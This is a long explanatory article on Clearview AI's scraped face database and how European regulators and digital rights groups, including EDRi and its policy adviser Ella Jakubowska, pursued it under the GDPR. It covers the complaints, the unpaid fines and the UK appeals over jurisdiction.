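# Ella Jakubowska on Clearview AI and European data protection enforcement

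## Clearview AI, the law it met in Europe and Jakubowska's role

Clearview AI is a US company that sells searches of a very large database of faces. A customer, usually a police force or another government agency, uploads a photograph of an unidentified person and receives matching photographs from the web, with links to the pages where they appeared. The company built the database by copying pictures from social media and other websites without asking the people in them. Clearview was little known until *The New York Times* wrote about it in January 2020.

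European data protection law covers photographs of people even when anyone can view them online. Members of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital rights organisations, complained to regulators about Clearview in 2021, and authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands later fined the company. Ella Jakubowska worked on facial recognition policy at EDRi in those years. She and Diego Naranjo, then EDRi's head of policy, led the writing of *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance* (2020), which argued that Europe should enforce its existing law and also ban biometric mass surveillance outright.

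### How the database works

According to Privacy International, one of the groups behind the 2021 complaints, Clearview's software automatically searches the web and collects images in which it detects a face. The company keeps each image along with the address of the page and other data attached to the image. This is called "untargeted scraping" because nobody draws up a list of people to look for. Lala (2023), in *Data collection via web scraping*, calls scraping in general ubiquitous, and search engines could not work without it.

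Clearview then uses a program to measure each face and turn it into a string of numbers called a face template. Two photographs of the same person produce similar templates. The company stores each template with the picture and its web address. When a client uploads a photograph, the program computes a template from it, compares that with all the stored templates and returns the closest. Unlike a passport gate, which compares a face with one document, a Clearview search for a single suspect checks everyone in the collection.

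The closest match may still be the wrong person. In January 2020, Matthias Marx, a member of the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, sent Clearview a photograph of himself and asked what the company held on him. Its first answer contained two pictures of him, according to Reclaim Your Face, a campaign that EDRi helped to found. An unsolicited second answer in May also contained eight pictures of other people. One person's results can't establish an error rate, but they show that a client may have to sort through pictures of the wrong people.

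People who stay off social media can still end up in Clearview's database through a picture on a friend's account or a sports club's website. Taking the picture down later does not remove Clearview's copy.

Clearview's database has grown very fast. In 2021 Privacy International quoted the company's claim to more than 3 billion facial images. By March 2022 the company was announcing over 20 billion, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition app up to 20B images*. Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images* (June 2024) gives a figure of 50 billion from Hoan Ton-That, then the company's chief executive. ID Tech Wire's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection signs Clearview AI deal for tactical targeting* (2026) puts the total at more than 60 billion in February 2026, and Biometric Update's company profile, *Clearview AI*, put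 it at over 70 billion by that autumn. European regulators used lower figures, 10 billion in the Italian decision of 2022 and over 30 billion in the Dutch decision of 2024. All these figures count images, not people, and the larger ones come from the company itself. If the company's figures are roughly right, most of the growth came after the first European fine.

### When the GDPR reaches a US company

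The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, is the EU's main law on personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person. Clearview has no office in the EU, but under Article 3(2) the regulation still binds such a company if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. Clearview sells to agencies and offers nothing to the people in its pictures, so the argument has mostly been about monitoring.

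Clearview told the data protection authority in Hamburg, where Marx had complained, that it does not monitor anyone and provides only a "snapshot of some photos available on the internet". The authority disagreed. According to Reclaim Your Face, it observed that the search results cover a period of time and that the database links each photograph to its source and associated data, which amounts to targeted recording of information. It also considered the use of the results for profiling a strong sign of monitoring.

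I̶t is this last point that matters most for a company of Clearview's kind.

It makes how the police use a search result relevant to the legal position of the company that supplied it. A single search can show years of a person's life by date and place, and it is hard to call that anything but monitoring. Clearview's defence is still a reasonable one, since its software does not follow people around and its index sits idle until a client searches it. Burt reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (2026) that the company was still arguing in Britain in October 2026 that its technology does not monitor behaviour, and that an order to delete data could end its business. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU.

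Once the GDPR applies, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data. Article 6 lists six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, somebody's vital interests, a public task, and the "legitimate interests" of the company or a third party. Clearview asks nobody's consent, has no contract with the people in its pictures, and is under no obligation in European law to collect those pictures. Realistically, that leaves legitimate interests, which a company can rely on only if the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh them.

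Article 9 is stricter and prohibits, in principle, the processing of biometric data to identify a person uniquely. Biometric data result from technical processing of bodily features and allow identification, so the article does not cover every photograph of a face, but it does cover a template computed from one. Clearview therefore falls under the prohibition when it computes the template, however one judges the copying of the photographs. Exceptions include explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public". Clearview speaks of "public images", but someone who posts a holiday picture has published the picture, not a template, and often the person in the picture is not the one who posted it.

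People can also use Article 15 to ask a company what data it holds on them and obtain a copy, and Article 17 to demand erasure in certain cases, including when the processing was unlawful. Both rights are awkward to use with a face database. Clearview can find a person only by searching for the face, so Marx had to supply a photograph to learn what the company had. It also asked him for a government identity document, which he did not send. In February 2020 it confirmed that it had deleted his search photograph, but its answer in May suggested that it had not. Even after erasure, Clearview's scraper can collect photographs of the same person again unless the company keeps some record of the face to filter against.

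National data protection authorities enforce these rules. They can order a company to stop processing data or to delete it, and for the most serious breaches they can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with an EU headquarters deals mainly with the authority of that country. Clearview has no EU headquarters, so each authority can act against it separately.

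A separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive, covers police forces, so it affects Clearview's customers more than Clearview. EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* explains that the directive allows police to process biometric data only under specific, strict criteria. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, also bans AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping.

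### EDRi, Reclaim Your Face and Jakubowska's posts

EDRi had 44 member organisations in May 2020. They are independent groups that bring their own cases, while the Brussels office works on EU law and publishes in the network's name. Privacy International's complaint against Clearview is therefore its own rather than EDRi's, and an unsigned EDRi article is evidence of the network's view, not necessarily of Jakubowska's.

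In November 2020 EDRi launched Reclaim Your Face with Access Now and five national groups: Bits of Freedom in the Netherlands, the Hermes Center in Italy, Homo Digitalis in Greece, Iuridicum Remedium in Czechia and the SHARE Foundation in Serbia. The campaign demanded a ban on biometric mass surveillance, EDRi's term for biometric processing that treats everyone within reach as someone to identify or track. In February 2021 it opened a European citizens' initiative, a formal petition that needed a million signatures within a year, with support from at least seven EU countries. The initiative fell short of these requirements. Meeting them would have obliged the European Commission to respond, but not to legislate.

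Most of the campaign's early targets were cameras in the streets of Belgrade, in the Italian city of Como and at French schools. Clearview runs no cameras, but the campaign also targeted the company and published Marx's story under a headline about how he had reclaimed his face.

Jakubowska was an intern at EDRi in December 2019. By May 2020 she was Policy and Campaigns Officer, and she still held that title when the citizens' initiative opened. The author note to about:intel's *The urgent need to #reclaimyourface* (2021) described her in May of that year as a policy adviser who helped drive the campaign. She had studied human rights and, before that, worked on digital transformation for an engineering and technology company. In November 2023 Jakubowska (2023) signed an opinion article for Euronews as Senior Policy Advisor. Clearview was a small part of her job. An undated profile, Social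 Europe's *Ella Jakubowska*, describes her as leading EDRi's work on facial recognition and biometrics, and on two other EU proposals, about child sexual abuse material online and the exchange of police data.

### What EDRi and Jakubowska said in 2020

Jakubowska's view of the GDPR predates the Clearview story. In EDRi's *Facial recognition and fundamental rights 101*, published on 4 December 2019 and credited to her at the end, she wrote that the regulation already protected images of faces from unlawful processing. She asked the EU to enforce it strongly and to consider what "existing or future legislation" might do about facial recognition. She later argued for both enforcement and new legislation, but here she only touched on new legislation and had not yet called for a ban.

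EDRi's *Stalked by your digital doppelganger?* (2020), the fourth article in the same series, came out on 29 January, eleven days after the *New York Times* report. It accused Clearview of "unlawfully scraping and analysing billions of facial images" and selling the results to police departments, which it said had used them with disregard for data protection. No European authority had yet ruled on the company, so "unlawfully" was EDRi's own judgment, and the article cites no GDPR provision to support it. The Hamburg authority agreed about a year later, at least with regard to Marx's biometric data.

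Jakubowska may well have written the January article, but this is not established. The article circulated under the byline "By EDRi", and the network's newsletter of that day, EDRi (2020), lists it without an author. The byline is little evidence either way, since copies of her December article carry it too. It is therefore safest to attribute the accusation against Clearview to EDRi.

Jakubowska is the lead author of *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance*, which EDRi published on 13 May 2020, while the Commission was consulting on its plans for AI regulation. Little of the 40-page paper concerns Clearview. In a passage on accountability, Jakubowska and Naranjo use the company as an example of private firms that profit from exploitative policing and gain power over states as well as people. In a short case study on social media scraping, they then raise concerns about the role of private companies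 in police work, weak public procurement, the security of Clearview's databases and the discrimination that inaccurate matches could cause.

They did not think Clearview was a lone offender. Facebook had analysed users' photographs for years in order to tag them, they pointed out, and the EU itself was funding SPIRIT, a research project with police partners in Greece, Britain, Serbia and Poland that aimed to match faces and correlate information from social media. I find this the most telling part of the case study

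, because the Commission, which EDRi was asking for a ban, was paying for work of a similar kind.

Another of their arguments is weaker. They warn that people whose faces serve as training data run an added risk, since a system is more likely to flag faces it was trained on. They cite no source for this, and they blur the difference between training data and the searchable collection. Developers use training pictures to teach a program how to measure faces in general. A person is exposed to Clearview's clients by having a template in the searchable collection, whether or not the company trained its software on the picture.

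The paper is stronger on enforcement. Jakubowska and Naranjo argue that European law, including the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive, already makes biometric mass surveillance illegal, but that governments have failed to apply it. They say states left their own data protection authorities "inadequately resourced and politically disempowered", so those who broke the law had little reason to stop. They call for more money and biometric expertise for the authorities, and for court cases to clarify how the two laws fit together, including when private companies pass data to the police. Clearview's business is an example of this, though they do not name the company at that point.

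They argue that a ban is needed even if the practice is already illegal, because the existing rules invite case-by-case argument over whether a use is necessary and proportionate or falls under an exception. In their view, mass surveillance violates the core of the right to privacy, so no purpose can justify it. For the same reason they rejected the Commission's idea of classing facial recognition as "high risk" and regulating it, writing that one does not risk-assess torture. This answers the charge of redundancy in principle but does less to solve the practical problem. A ban also has to be enforced, and an authority too poor to apply the GDPR will not find a new prohibition much cheaper to enforce, although a flat rule does leave a company less to dispute.

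In its 2020 paper, EDRi called for a ban on biometric processing in public spaces that leads to mass surveillance. This ban would cover Clearview only because EDRi counted online spaces as public. EDRi did not propose a separate ban on scraping faces into databases, which the AI Act later introduced. Jakubowska did not mention Clearview in the parts of her launch statement that EUbusiness (2020) quotes. She spoke of the pandemic, and of surveillance that would make its "emergency states of suspicion" permanent.

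In June 2020 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, gave a first official view in response to questions from members of the European Parliament. It said that police use of a service such as Clearview would "likely not be consistent with the EU data protection regime", as quoted in Statewatch's *Controversial US facial recognition technology likely illegal, EU body says*. The Swedish authority went further in February 2021 and found that a police force had processed biometric data unlawfully by using Clearview, according to EDRi's *About ClearviewAI’s mockery of human rights*. Neither step required Clearview itself to delete any facial images.

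## Bringing the complaints, 2020 to 2021

Matthias Marx sent Clearview his access request two days after the *New York Times* report of January 2020. Clearview's reply showed that it had processed his biometric data. It had never asked for his consent. Marx lived in Hamburg, so he complained to the data protection authority there.

### One face in Hamburg

The authority first rejected his complaint because it thought the GDPR did not apply to Clearview, according to EDRi's *How to Reclaim Your Face From Clearview AI* (2021). Marx's club wrote that article with noyb, a Vienna-based privacy group fronted by Max Schrems, best known for his legal fights with Facebook. After further submissions, the authority opened a preliminary investigation, and noyb offered Marx its support. In August 2020 the authority ordered Clearview to answer 17 questions or face penalties. By then it had decided that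 the GDPR did apply, according to MLex's *Clearview AI must answer Hamburg authority's questions on data processing* (2020). Clearview replied in September. At least one of its answers that year must have been late or incomplete, since GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *ETid 1035* lists a €10,000 fine from 2020 for failing to give the authority information.

On 27 January 2021 the authority sent Clearview its view of the case in a letter that noyb (2021) put online. The authority classed the "hash value" (here, the template) that Clearview computes from each face as biometric data. It found that no exception to the prohibition in Article 9 applied, since Marx had not consented.

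This reasoning covers practically every European in the database, but the authority proposed ordering Clearview to delete only one template and did not ask it to delete Marx's photographs. The order was not yet final, and Clearview had until 12 February to comment, according to noyb's *Clearview AI deemed illegal in the EU, but only partial deletion ordered* (2021).

noyb objected to both limits. Marx himself complained that Clearview "doesn't even have to delete the pictures that show me", and as long as the company had the pictures it could compute a new template from them. The larger problem was everyone else. Each European would have to submit a separate complaint to get the same result, and Marx's had taken about a year. noyb thought this put the burden on the wrong side, because the collection was illegal whether or not anyone complained. (It still advised people to ask Clearview for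 their data and complain, there being no better remedy at the time.)

noyb had asked for an order banning the collection of any European resident's photographs. It was right that an authority can go beyond the individual complaint, since Article 58 allows it to ban processing outright. An EU-wide ban issued from Hamburg is harder to defend. Article 55 gives each authority its powers on the territory of its own member state, and Hamburg's is only one of several regional authorities in Germany. A ban limited to people in Hamburg would have been on safer ground and would still have protected far more people than Marx.

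The case then progressed slowly. noyb's log of its exchanges with the authority shows repeated requests for updates and, in February 2022, an agreement to wait for further evidence. That April, EDRi's *About ClearviewAI's mockery of human rights, those fighting it* (2022) reported that Clearview had deleted only Marx's data and that the case was still open.

### Access requests as evidence

On 27 May 2021 four organisations filed a broader set of complaints against Clearview AI. Privacy International complained to the British and French data protection authorities, the Hermes Center to the Italian authority, Homo Digitalis to the Greek and noyb to the Austrian.

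Like Marx, they used access requests to find out what Clearview held. In Greece, Homo Digitalis complained on behalf of Marina Zacharopoulou, a lawyer and one of its members, according to Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022). An access reply is good evidence because it comes from the company. If Clearview searches for someone's face and returns pictures of her, it can hardly deny that it has processed her face. The reply also shows that her own data are at stake, and the GDPR gives people in that position the right to complain.

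A few replies gave little evidence of scale, so the groups relied on Clearview's own claim of more than 3 billion images and on Privacy International's technical analysis. noyb's complaint also explained the software in some detail, including the 512 data points that represent each face (Jasserand, 2021, *Facial Recognition in the Wild*). Catherine Jasserand, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, went through the main legal issues in a talk that November, which is a useful check on the groups' own account.

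Clearview did not dispute the replies. Meyer (2021), in *European privacy activists launch international assault on Clearview AI's facial recognition service*, quotes its statement that they "only contain publicly available information, just like thousands of others we have processed". This is an odd defence, since it confirms the practice the groups were complaining about.

### Does the GDPR apply?

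Everything else in the complaints depended on whether European data protection law applied to Clearview. EDRi's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* (2021), which summarises the arguments, bases this on the "mass processing of European residents' personal data". That differs slightly from the legal test, which for Clearview depended on monitoring, and Jasserand notes that a person's location counts, not their place of residence. noyb's lawyer Alan Dahi compared Clearview to an American tourist who has to follow German rules on the Autobahn, but the comparison overlooks the difficulty that Clearview, unlike the tourist, is not in Germany.

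The Hamburg authority had already accepted the better argument, that Clearview monitors people by archiving their pictures over time along with the sources. Jasserand reports this argument without objection. It is still an interpretation, and the authority had at first rejected Marx's complaint.

Clearview answered that it had "never had any contracts with any EU customer" and was not available to EU customers at the time. Its executives also maintained that the GDPR does not apply to a US firm with no EU offices, according to Biometric Update's *Greek regulator fines Clearview €20M and orders biometric data deleted*. But the monitoring rule requires no office or customer in Europe, so neither point would exempt Clearview if it monitors people there.

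The statement about customers was also narrower than it sounds, because police can use a service on trial without a contract. The Swedish authority had already found that a police force used Clearview. EDRi later reported that in October 2021 Belgium's interior ministry, after first denying it, confirmed that the federal police had used the service too. The Belgian use came out of a trial that Clearview had given a Europol task force.

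### Consent, legitimate interests and "public" faces

Nobody claimed that Clearview had people's consent. According to Jasserand, an earlier version of its privacy policy relied on legitimate interests. Jasserand rejects this because the company's interest is purely commercial, some of the data are sensitive and people do not expect their pictures to be used this way. The first reason is weak on its own, because the GDPR's recitals accept direct marketing, which is also commercial, as a possible legitimate interest. Clearview could also point to the interests of others, since it said that it had helped American police to "save children from sexual predators".

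That is a serious interest, and a regulator would have to weigh it. But Clearview serves it by keeping the faces of billions of people nobody suspects of anything, which makes the balancing test very hard to pass. Passing would not be enough, because legitimate interests can justify processing ordinary personal data under Article 6, but Clearview's templates also need an exception under Article 9, and legitimate interests are not one.

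The exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public" is therefore important. Clearview argued that its pictures were publicly available. Jasserand answers that the exception is narrow and applies only when people have disclosed the data themselves, voluntarily, and should expect the further use. The requirement about expectations is an interpretation, not part of the article's wording. Clearview's best case would be a politician who posts her own portrait on an open page, since she has plainly made her face public, though not a biometric template of it.

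But other people posted many of the pictures in the database. To rely on the exception, the company would need to know who published each picture and why, and nothing in the published accounts of its system suggests that it checks. This is probably the strongest part of the complaints, because it applies to the whole database and does not depend on how one weighs privacy against solving crimes.

### Transparency, purpose and the police

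The groups also accused Clearview of breaching the principles of transparency and purpose limitation. On transparency, Jasserand agrees that the company should have notified people that it was processing their data. Clearview could have replied that Article 14 of the GDPR excuses a company from informing people individually where that would take disproportionate effort, and that it has no contact details for most of the people whose faces it holds. A company relying on this exception must still protect people in other ways, including by publishing the information. A privacy policy on a website that few Europeans had heard of is a poor substitute for individual notice, but this breach is less clear-cut than the lack of consent.

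Purpose limitation means that a company must collect data for a stated purpose and not reuse it for an incompatible one. The groups argued that people post pictures to share them, not to help the police identify them. Ioannis Kouvakas, a legal officer at Privacy International, said that extracting facial features went far beyond what people could expect online. This argument is persuasive as a matter of fairness but more open to dispute as a strict reading of the rule, because Clearview could answer that it collected the pictures for face searches from the start and never changed its purpose. The groups needed regulators to consider the purpose of the original publication as well. noyb and the Chaos Computer Club had already said in February that they wanted decisions on this point, which the Hamburg authority had not addressed.

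The remaining argument concerned police use of Clearview. Under the Law Enforcement Directive, police may process personal data only where a task based on law requires it, and biometric data only where strictly necessary and with safeguards. The groups argued that searching a private company's database of scraped faces met none of these conditions. The European Data Protection Board had already raised serious doubts that any EU or national law allowed it, as Jasserand recounts, and Sweden's data protection authority had fined the Swedish police about €250,000, partly for not assessing the risks beforehand.

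It is a good argument against the police, but the complaints were against Clearview. Homo Digitalis (2021) reports that the Greek police denied ever using the service when the organisation asked them. The argument could still weaken a defence in these complaints, since Clearview could not easily present itself as serving lawful police work in Europe if police there could not lawfully use it.

### Why five regulators

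Clearview had no EU headquarters and therefore no lead authority, the regulator that normally handles a company's cross-border cases and consults the others. Each regulator could act only for its own territory. The groups also accused Clearview of failing to appoint an EU representative, as the GDPR requires of many foreign companies, but appointing one would not have given it a lead authority. When the Austrian authority decided noyb's complaint, the European Data Protection Board's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023) classed it as a "national case", even though the database was the same everywhere. Britain had left the EU and would have needed its own complaint anyway, which Privacy International made under the British version of the GDPR.

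This had one advantage for complainants, since a slow regulator in one country could not hold up the rest. The disadvantage was that 23 EU member states had no complaint, because only four of the five were filed in EU countries.

The groups hoped to make up for this through coordination. European authorities can discuss such cases in the European Data Protection Board, and Privacy International expected the regulators to "join forces in ruling that Clearview's practices have no place in Europe". It thought a common ruling would affect the company's business worldwide. This is plausible, because it is hard to tell from a scraped photograph where the person lives, and a company facing the same order across Europe might find it simpler to change the whole system. But filing the complaints on the same day did not oblige regulators to decide together. In November 2021 Jasserand was still asking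 whether they would give a coordinated answer.

The groups also said that the regulators had three months to respond. Under the GDPR, that deadline applies to telling a complainant about progress, not to reaching a decision. According to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*, the French authority took almost seven months to issue its first decision, and the Austrian authority took nearly two years.

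### EDRi's article and the citizens' initiative

On 2 June 2021, EDRi republished an article about the complaints that Privacy International had written and published on its own site. The legal arguments in it are therefore Privacy International's. In the article, Privacy International asks regulators for coordinated enforcement and does not mention a new law. Below it, EDRi added an appeal to sign the European citizens' initiative for a ban on biometric mass surveillance. Homo Digitalis also linked the complaints to the initiative in its own announcement, calling support for the initiative "also important".

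In the first version of the initiative, from October 2020, the organisers asked for a ban and also wanted the Commission to start infringement procedures, which are legal actions against governments that break EU law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 7.1.2021 on the request for registration* (2021) explains that the Commission would not register the second request because a citizens' initiative can only request new legislation. The organisers submitted an amended version in December 2020. The limit on what an initiative can request is partly why the appeal under the Clearview article asked only for a new law.

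In the amended text, the initiative's organisers still treated existing law as the foundation, asking for a law that would "build upon, and fully respect" the general prohibitions in the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive. They complained in an annex that the existing principles were subject to broad exceptions. Jakubowska and Naranjo had argued much the same in 2020. The stated objectives cover private companies as well as public bodies but do not mention scraping or face databases. Still, the initiative overlapped with the Clearview complaints in both ideas and people. Naranjo and Riccardo Coluccini were the initiative's official contacts, and Coluccini was also among the individuals who complained about Clearview in Italy.

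Jakubowska is not known to have commented on the complaints in 2021. Her public statements that year were about the initiative. In January, EUbusiness quoted her as saying that the campaign stood for a society where people can live "without being treated as suspicious for who we are or how we look". She also presented the initiative at the Chaos Computer Club's online congress. The announcement of her talk, *Reclaim Your Face!*, does not mention Clearview, although Marx belonged to the club.

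The initiative had from 17 February 2021 to 1 August 2022 to collect signatures, longer than the usual year, according to Reclaim Your Face's *Statement of Support Form for the European Citizens' Initiative* (2021). It collected 78,092 of the million it needed, according to Reclaim Your Face's *How do we make a change?*. Almost 30,000 came from Germany. Reclaim Your Face pointed out that all six initiatives that had ever reached a million had used targeted advertising on social media, which it had refused to do. That may explain part of the shortfall, but most of the roughly 90 initiatives started by then had failed, and the campaign did not say how many of those had advertised. After the deadline, the campaign turned to the negotiations on the AI Act.

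## Fining Clearview and trying to make it comply

Italy imposed the first large European fine on Clearview in February 2022, and Greece, France and the Netherlands followed over the next two and a half years. By April 2025 the company had not paid any of these fines, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), a joint investigation by Greek and Italian newsrooms. Clearview does not appear to have deleted its European data either, although that is hard to check from outside the company.

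The complaints of May 2021 led to only some of these decisions. Homo Digitalis's complaint led to the Greek one, according to the Hellenic Data Protection Authority's *Imposition of fine on Clearview AI, Inc* (2022), and noyb's led to the Austrian one. But the Italian authority opened its case on its own initiative after press reports, though it also received complaints, according to *Facial recognition* (2022), one of the national authorities' decision summaries that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) republishes. The Dutch authority also opened its own investigation, according to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. In France, people had already been complaining for a year when Privacy International filed its complaint.

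| Decision | Origin | Breaches found | Fine | Order | Payment and deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 10 February 2022 | Own inquiry after press reports; complaints in 2021 | No legal basis; biometric data; transparency; purpose and storage limitation; access; no EU representative | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete, appoint a representative | Unpaid in April 2025; data reportedly still held |
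| Greece, 13 July 2022 | Homo Digitalis's complaint | No legal basis; biometric data; transparency; access; no EU representative | €20 million | Answer the access request, stop collecting, delete | Unpaid in April 2025; no sign of deletion |
| France, 17 October 2022 | Complaints from May 2020; no reply to an order of November 2021 | No legal basis; access; erasure; failure to cooperate | €20 million | Stop collecting without a legal basis, delete | Unpaid in April 2025; no proof of deletion |
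| France, 13 April 2023 | No proof of compliance with the October order | Non-compliance with that order | €5.2 million penalty | None new | Unpaid in April 2025 |
| Austria, 10 May 2023 | noyb's complaint | No legal basis; biometric data; no EU representative | None | Delete the complainant's data, appoint a representative | No fine to pay; deletion unknown |
| Netherlands, 16 May 2024, announced 3 September | Own inquiry; complaints | No legal basis; biometric data; transparency; access; no EU representative | €30.5 million | Four orders to end the violations, with penalties of up to €5.1 million | Unpaid in April 2025; violations continuing when the authority decided |

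The authorities agreed that Clearview had no legal basis, but they did not all accept the same arguments. Italy found a breach of purpose limitation, which the Greek, French and Dutch summaries do not mention. France left out Article 9, the prohibition on biometric identification, and relied on Article 6 and people's rights of access and erasure. When Clearview compared itself to Google Search, the Italian authority replied that Clearview, unlike an ordinary search engine, processes the images and keeps them as they were when it collected them.

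The four fines add up to €90.5 million. noyb's total of "roughly 100 million euros" for the same four countries presumably includes the French penalty, which brings the sum to €95.7 million. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint from Austrian NGO over EU data collection* gives the same round figure but also counts the UK, whose fine was worth about €9 million. With both the British fine and the French penalty, the total is €104.7 million. The additional Dutch penalties do not belong in a total of fines imposed because they were only a possibility when the authority announced them.

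### How France escalated

Clearview at first responded to the French authority, the CNIL, answering a questionnaire in November 2020, according to the CNIL's *Restricted Committee Deliberation No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022 concerning CLEARVIEW AI* (2022). A year later the CNIL gave it two months to comply with the GDPR. Clearview did not respond to the order or to two reminders, and it did not attend its hearing in October 2022, although someone had signed for the summons.

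The CNIL then fined Clearview €20 million and threatened a further €100,000 a day, SecurityWeek reported. Clearview again had two months to show it had complied but sent nothing, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023). The resulting penalty of €5.2 million, equal to 52 days at the daily rate, added to what Clearview already owed and was not paying.

Austria's authority went less far, ordering Clearview to erase the complainant's data and name an EU representative but issuing neither a fine nor a general ban. noyb's lawyer Felix Mikolasch objected that the processing seemed to be illegal only "if you complain", as quoted in IAPP's *Austria's DPA rules on Clearview AI's data processing*. noyb had made the same objection in Hamburg two years earlier.

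### What EDRi published about the fines

Guest authors Laura Carrer of the Hermes Center and Riccardo Coluccini wrote EDRi's comment on the Italian fine, *Italian DPA fines Clearview AI for illegally monitoring and processing biometric data* (2022). They called the decision a step towards banning "all sorts of biometric surveillance practices". On the Greek fine, the EDRi-led campaign Reclaim Your Face published Homo Digitalis's own text, *A big success for Homo Digitalis*.

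Jakubowska wrote neither of these. It is unclear whether she commented on the individual fines when they were announced, or whether EDRi's Brussels office commented on the French and Dutch ones.

### Could Clearview delete only Europeans?

Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, said that a photograph does not show whether someone is a French citizen and that "it is impossible to delete data from French residents". The authorities' orders cover people located in the country, regardless of citizenship, but a photograph does not reliably show where someone is located either.

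Still, Clearview has done something similar in Illinois. After a settlement there in May 2022, it blocked searches of photographs whose location data placed them in the state. It also stopped computing templates from images on Illinois servers or from web addresses containing words such as "Chicago". Clearview's lawyer gave these details in evidence in Britain, and the Upper Tribunal set them out in *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025).

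Clearview could filter out French web addresses in the same way. The result would be very incomplete, because only about 2% of its images carried location data in January 2022 and a Parisian's face may well be on an American site. The filter would also have to keep running, since by one estimate the database was growing by 75 million images a day. Ton-That was therefore right that Clearview cannot identify every French resident, but that does not explain why the company sent the CNIL no evidence of even a partial effort. To comply fully, Clearview might have to delete far more images than those of Europeans.

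### The British test of jurisdiction

Clearview did not challenge the EU decisions in court, according to noyb. It did appeal in Britain, where the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined it £7,552,800 in May 2022 and ordered it to stop using UK residents' data and delete what it had. The ICO had earlier proposed a fine of over £17 million.

In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal ruled that the ICO had no jurisdiction. The tribunal accepted that Clearview's processing was related to monitoring people's behaviour in the UK. But Article 2(2)(a) excludes activities outside the scope of EU law from the GDPR, and the tribunal found that this covered Clearview's processing for foreign police and security agencies. DIGIT later reported incorrectly that the tribunal had found no monitoring of people's behaviour in the UK.

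The ICO appealed, Privacy International intervened on its side, and three judges of the Upper Tribunal reversed the result in October 2025. They considered both the EU regulation and the British version because some of the processing took place before the UK left the EU's legal system at the end of 2020.

Privacy International's *Clearview and the long arm of the law* recounts Clearview's argument that monitoring requires active "watchfulness" and that it gathers data passively, by automated means. The judges disagreed, holding that it is enough for a company to collect and sort data with a view to possible later profiling, even if nobody ever looks at the result. They also held that Clearview's processing would be covered even if only its clients did the monitoring, because Article 3(2) extends to processing "related to" monitoring by someone else.

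The CNIL had reached the same conclusion for slightly different reasons. It treated each search result as a profile, because the linked pages may reveal a person's habits, job or whereabouts. A client who repeats the search later can see what has changed. The CNIL also counted posting a photograph as "behaviour", which seems doubtful when somebody else posted it.

Clearview's position has some support in the EDPB's own guidelines, which the CNIL quotes. Under those guidelines, not all online collection of personal data counts as monitoring, and the company's purpose matters. Clearview would say its purpose is to identify people. But a client who uploads a stranger's face usually wants to learn more than the person's name, and Clearview designed the results page to provide that information. I think the regulators have the stronger argument, although the Upper Tribunal's definition is broad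 enough to worry other companies that build large archives of people's data.

Clearview's other argument was that its work and its clients' state functions were "effectively merged", and that one country should not regulate how another's government operates. The judges found Clearview and its clients no more merged than any two parties that exchange data electronically. They also read the exclusion in Article 2(2)(a) as covering only activities that member states have reserved for themselves. An order against Clearview would deprive foreign police of some search results, but it would not tell them how to investigate crimes. Almost any rule for a company that supplies a government would have a similar effect.

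Clearview received permission to appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. In *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*, Crane (2026) expected the case to interest many data protection lawyers.

Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three grounds as Privacy International described them, so Clearview's case comes through an opponent's summary:

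- whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour;
- whether its processing is related to monitoring by its clients;
- whether serving foreign states exempts that processing.

Privacy International argues that Clearview must lose the whole appeal if the court finds that the company itself monitors people. The third ground would then fail, because Clearview does not claim a state's immunity for its own activities.

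No judgment appears to have come out by early December 2026. If the ICO wins, the case is due to return to the First-tier Tribunal, which has yet to decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine was right. If Clearview wins, the EU decisions will still stand, but the company will be able to cite a senior court's reading of nearly identical legislation against them.

### Why the fines go unpaid

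When a company in Greece does not pay a data protection fine, the tax authority collects it. A spokesperson for the Greek data protection authority told Solomon that it could not even begin the collection procedure because Clearview has no business in Greece. Experts told Solomon that European regulators have had more success with Google, Amazon and Meta, which have an established presence in the EU.

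The remaining option is to enforce the fines in the United States. But according to a 2021 study for the EDPB, many countries, including the US, do not treat foreign administrative penalties as binding. Fines fall under public law, which states generally do not enforce for one another without a treaty, and EU countries have no such treaty with the US.

Greece and Italy have struggled even to notify Clearview formally. The Greek consulate in New York tried to serve the decision, but recorded in September 2024 that no representative of the company had come to receive it. Italy also tried through its consulate and got no reply. The Italian state's lawyers then advised the country's authority to hire an American law firm.

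Guido Scorza, a member of the Italian authority, was more hopeful. He was working with the US Federal Trade Commission to notify Clearview and suggested that an American judge could then order it to cooperate, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*. But even after notification, the judge would need a reason to enforce a foreign state's penalty, and Scorza complained that there was no international convention to rely on.

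The Greek authority seems never to have expected Clearview to pay. Two of Solomon's sources said it considered a reprimand but chose the maximum fine for its symbolic weight. One official called this "name and shame", which probably works better on a company with European customers to lose.

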